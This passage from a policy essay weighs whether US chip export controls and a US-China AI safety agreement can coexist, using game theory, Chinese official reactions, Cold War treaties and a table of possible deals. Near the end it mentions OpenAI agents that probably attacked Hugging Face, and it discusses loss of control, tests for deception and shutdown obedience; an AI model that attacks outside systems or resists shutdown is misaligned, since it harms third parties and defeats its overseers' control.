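Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each would prefer that both hold back but fears that the other won't. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each does better by racing whatever the other does. An example with invented payoffs for the United States shows the difference:

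| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **The US holds back** | 4 | 0 |
| **The US races** | 3 | 2 |

If Washington thinks China will hold back with probability *q*, holding back is worth 4*q* to Washington and racing is worth 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), so holding back is better when *q* is above two thirds. If racing while China held back were worth 3.8 instead of 3, *q* would have to be above about 91 percent. If it were worth 5, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma, and Washington would race however much it trusted Beijing.

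Agreement is therefore nearly impossible if AI is winner-takes-all, as some politicians say. Trump has described it this way, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said of a Chinese lead that "nothing else would matter". Amodei's image of Marines facing medieval swordsmen also makes a lead seem decisive, but he fears losing control of AI too, which makes racing less attractive.

The New Indian Express describes a more detailed model of a two-country race by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark leads. The model varies the gap between the countries, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control and the uncertainty about whether the prize exists. In one outcome, called Subversion, the leader would pause but the laggard would use the pause to catch up. The columnist thinks Amodei's essay assumes this situation. According to the column, the model predicts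 that Subversion ends when the laggard comes to see a catastrophe as more harmful, rather than when its chip supply falls.

If that is right, persuading Chinese leaders that AI is dangerous would do more to bring about an agreement than withholding chips would. Amodei made a similar point in 2025 when he asked for better evidence of danger. But a two-player model leaves out a lot, including the possibility that fewer chips would slow the trailing player enough that the leader could safely pause on its own.

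### Is China racing?

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, questioned whether the US and China are in a race. He found little evidence that the Chinese government was pursuing superintelligence as a strategic goal, and argued that American talk of a race could start one. Chinese policy has focused more on using AI throughout the economy.

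*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the mechanism as a security dilemma. One country takes a step it considers defensive, its rival sees aggression and responds, and the response seems to confirm the first country's fears. The post criticises Amodei for not discussing this.

The dilemma could do the most harm over Taiwan. The Cairo Review essay warns that Beijing might act against the island if it believed American companies were close to a decisive advantage using chips made there. A policy meant to prevent Chinese domination would then have made war more likely.

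Anthropic replies that China is the only other country with well-funded, highly talented companies trying to build frontier AI, and that Beijing has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips. But a government can finance such companies mainly to strengthen its economy, without planning to dominate anyone. Its army could still use the models, so Amodei's worry about what China could do holds even if Ó hÉigeartaigh is right about what it intends. The case for alarm in 2025 was weaker than the language of a race suggested, and Anthropic's public statements didn't distinguish between China's capabilities and its intentions.

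Zvi supports the three chip export bills before Congress but objects to Anthropic's conduct. He argues that by racing towards superintelligence, the company induces others to do the same, even while it shows that safety practices are possible. The argument applies most directly to Anthropic's American competitors, but Chinese companies following a few months behind also benefit from whatever Anthropic proves possible.

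### Deals between unequal rivals

Cold War history gives Anthropic's case some support. In 1963 the United States had at least six times as many nuclear warheads as the Soviet Union. That year the two countries set up a hotline between Washington and Moscow and, with Britain, signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which ended their nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water. The United States and its allies were restricting sales of advanced technology, including computers, to the Soviet bloc at the time, but this didn't prevent the agreements.

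China's response to the 1963 treaty supports the critics. China had no bomb at the time, denounced the treaty as a fraud by the nuclear powers and tested its first weapon in October 1964. It signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests only in 1996, after 45 tests of its own. A country that was behind but already had the weapon accepted limits that suited it, while a country without the weapon rejected limits that could have kept it from getting one.

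The SALT agreement of 1972, which limited the number of missile launchers on each side, came only after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up in long-range missiles. The evidence comes from one rivalry and one technology, but there the two sides agreed on communication and narrow bans while the United States had a large lead, and limited their main weapons only near parity. Anthropic hopes for an agreement like SALT while the United States has a large lead.

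These treaties also depended on verification. Underground tests were hard to detect from a distance, so the 1963 treaty allowed them. Satellites could count the launchers that SALT limited. The New Indian Express points out that a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions.

### What Beijing says

Chinese state media responded to Amodei's September essay within two days. The People's Daily article *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), reprinted from the nationalist newspaper Global Times, quotes his prediction that the proposed restrictions would widen America's lead "significantly over the next 3-5 years". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, called the essay contradictory because Amodei said that global pacing needed China's cooperation but also asked for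 measures to slow China down.

Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University attributed the proposals partly to competition from cheap Chinese open models. Liu Shaoshan, an AI researcher in Shenzhen who used to work with Amodei, said that portraying AI as decisive for national security turns a technology company into "strategic infrastructure" and raises its value. A state newspaper published these comments, and it had reason to choose critics. But American investors and bloggers made the same complaint about Anthropic's motives, and Amodei has to answer the contradiction Xiang pointed out regardless of who raises it.

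Chinese officials reacted as well as newspapers. Kendra Schaefer, who follows Chinese technology policy at the consultancy Trivium China, said on the Trivium China Podcast that Beijing issued a diplomatic statement rejecting a coordinated slowdown. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay in which he discussed some of AI's existential risks and indirectly accused American companies of hypocrisy.

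Schaefer thinks China takes AI risk seriously but won't accept the premise that its own progress is the problem. Washington and Beijing can therefore agree that AI is dangerous and still disagree about what to discuss. Anthropic would start with Chinese labs' weak safeguards and their copying of American models, while Chinese officials would start with American restrictions.

The two governments disagree just as sharply about distillation, which Anthropic calls industrial espionage. According to Trivium, China now argues that banning it would be an unfair trade practice and would prove that the United States wants technological hegemony. Neither government is likely to compromise on this to get a safety agreement, because distillation affects the size of the lead.

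### What China does about safety

China regulates AI more than the United States does in some respects. Since 2023 it has required companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering many public chatbots. Those rules mainly concern content that could affect public opinion, including criticism of the state. An official framework on AI safety also covers loss of control, but it is guidance rather than law. At the Paris summit in early 2025, China presented a network of research organisations as its counterpart to the Western AI safety institutes.

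Chinese companies' safety practice looks weaker. Anthropic reports that by 2025 only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results, and none had published results on biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear risks. Publication is an imperfect measure, because a company may run tests and give the results only to the government. The independent tests are better evidence, and in those Chinese models answered dangerous requests far more often than American ones.

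Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, and Schaefer says this openness has become a geopolitical position. About 70 percent of the modified models on Hugging Face now build on Chinese ones. She thinks a major security incident could change Beijing's mind about openness, but judging by its handling of COVID-19, she expects it would shut down releases instead of sharing what had happened.

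### The dialogue agreed in September

American and Chinese officials had already met in Geneva in May 2024, where the Americans raised China's misuse of AI and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. That November the two countries agreed that AI should not make decisions about using nuclear weapons. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) cites the agreement as a precedent for narrow deals between rivals.

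The nuclear agreement also bears on a claim in The Cairo Review that American policy has blocked progress on international safety rules. The two countries reached it two years after the United States imposed its first sweeping chip controls. But it required very little of either side, since neither had announced any plan to let a machine make launch decisions. So far, chip controls seem to leave room for agreements that require small concessions, but nobody has tested whether the same is true when the concessions are large.

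Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, less than two weeks after Amodei's essay. The White House then announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue. Washington calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios, while Beijing called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement, The Express Tribune reported.

Trivium expected the talks to begin in November. In a footnote to his 30 November essay, Amodei praised the White House for the incident hotline and for encouraging further cooperation, but he did not mention a meeting, so it is unclear from the footnote whether the talks had started. Schaefer expected the two sides' different starting points to make the talks difficult.

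Talks between the US Treasury and Chinese economic planners may offer a second route to cooperation. The Korea Times describes them as covering financial stability and misuse of AI by criminals and other hostile groups, and suggests adding loss of control over AI to the agenda. Misuse by terrorists and criminals is a good subject to begin with because neither government has to admit that it is the threat.

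If Congress passes the chip bills in the American defence budget and Beijing still attends the talks, Amodei's combination of pressure and negotiation will look more plausible. His critics will have their best evidence so far if Beijing withdraws and cites the bills as the reason.

### Agreements that could survive chip denial

An agreement with China can coexist with chip controls if it benefits China even while China is behind in AI, and if neither side has to inspect the other's most secret work.

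| Agreement | Why China might accept it while behind | Main obstacle | Compatible with chip denial? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident hotline | A runaway system could spread across borders | Each side may hide its failures | Yes |
| Shared testing methods | Free help in finding dangerous faults | Some tests reveal how to do harm | Yes |
| Safeguards against biological weapons | An epidemic would reach China too | Open-weight models | Probably |
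| Speed limit on AI that improves itself | Protection against an American breakaway | Nobody can yet measure it from outside | Probably not |
| Full pause | Stops the leader as well | Verification, and China's place behind the United States | Probably not |

A hotline needs little trust because each country chooses what to report, but that also lets countries withhold or delay reports. OpenAI took several days to find out that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, and a government that feared embarrassment could take much longer to report an incident. The hotline would be more useful if countries agreed beforehand which incidents to report and within how many hours.

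Sharing safety methods should be even easier. Amodei said in 2025 that he would be happy for DeepSeek to copy Anthropic's techniques for making models more reliable. Experts could share ways to detect deception or test whether a model obeys a shutdown order, while keeping the details of weapons tests classified.

The United States and China both belong to the Biological Weapons Convention, so a promise not to make such weapons with AI would add little. Shared safeguards, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and training models to refuse dangerous requests, would add more. But a company can't enforce refusals in a model that people have downloaded. A serious agreement would therefore have to set a point at which developers stop releasing model weights, and that would require Beijing to limit a practice that has won it influence abroad.

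A speed limit would be much harder. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, founders of the security company Gladstone AI, discussed the prospects with Shapira in *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, drawing on interviews with arms control negotiators. They don't expect a treaty on the present course, because the Senate would have to ratify it and nobody has the technology to verify Chinese compliance with confidence. They expect Trump and Xi to reach an emergency agreement after an AI disaster kills people, and they want Washington to prepare now to enforce it.

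Chip policy could help or hinder that preparation. Chips that report their location, as the Chip Security Act would require, might help inspectors count the computers in a declared data centre. American officials could not track Huawei's chips this way unless China allowed it. If Washington wanted a speed limit it could check, it might have to offer China a limited number of trackable chips in monitored data centres, which would mean relaxing the controls Amodei wants to keep.
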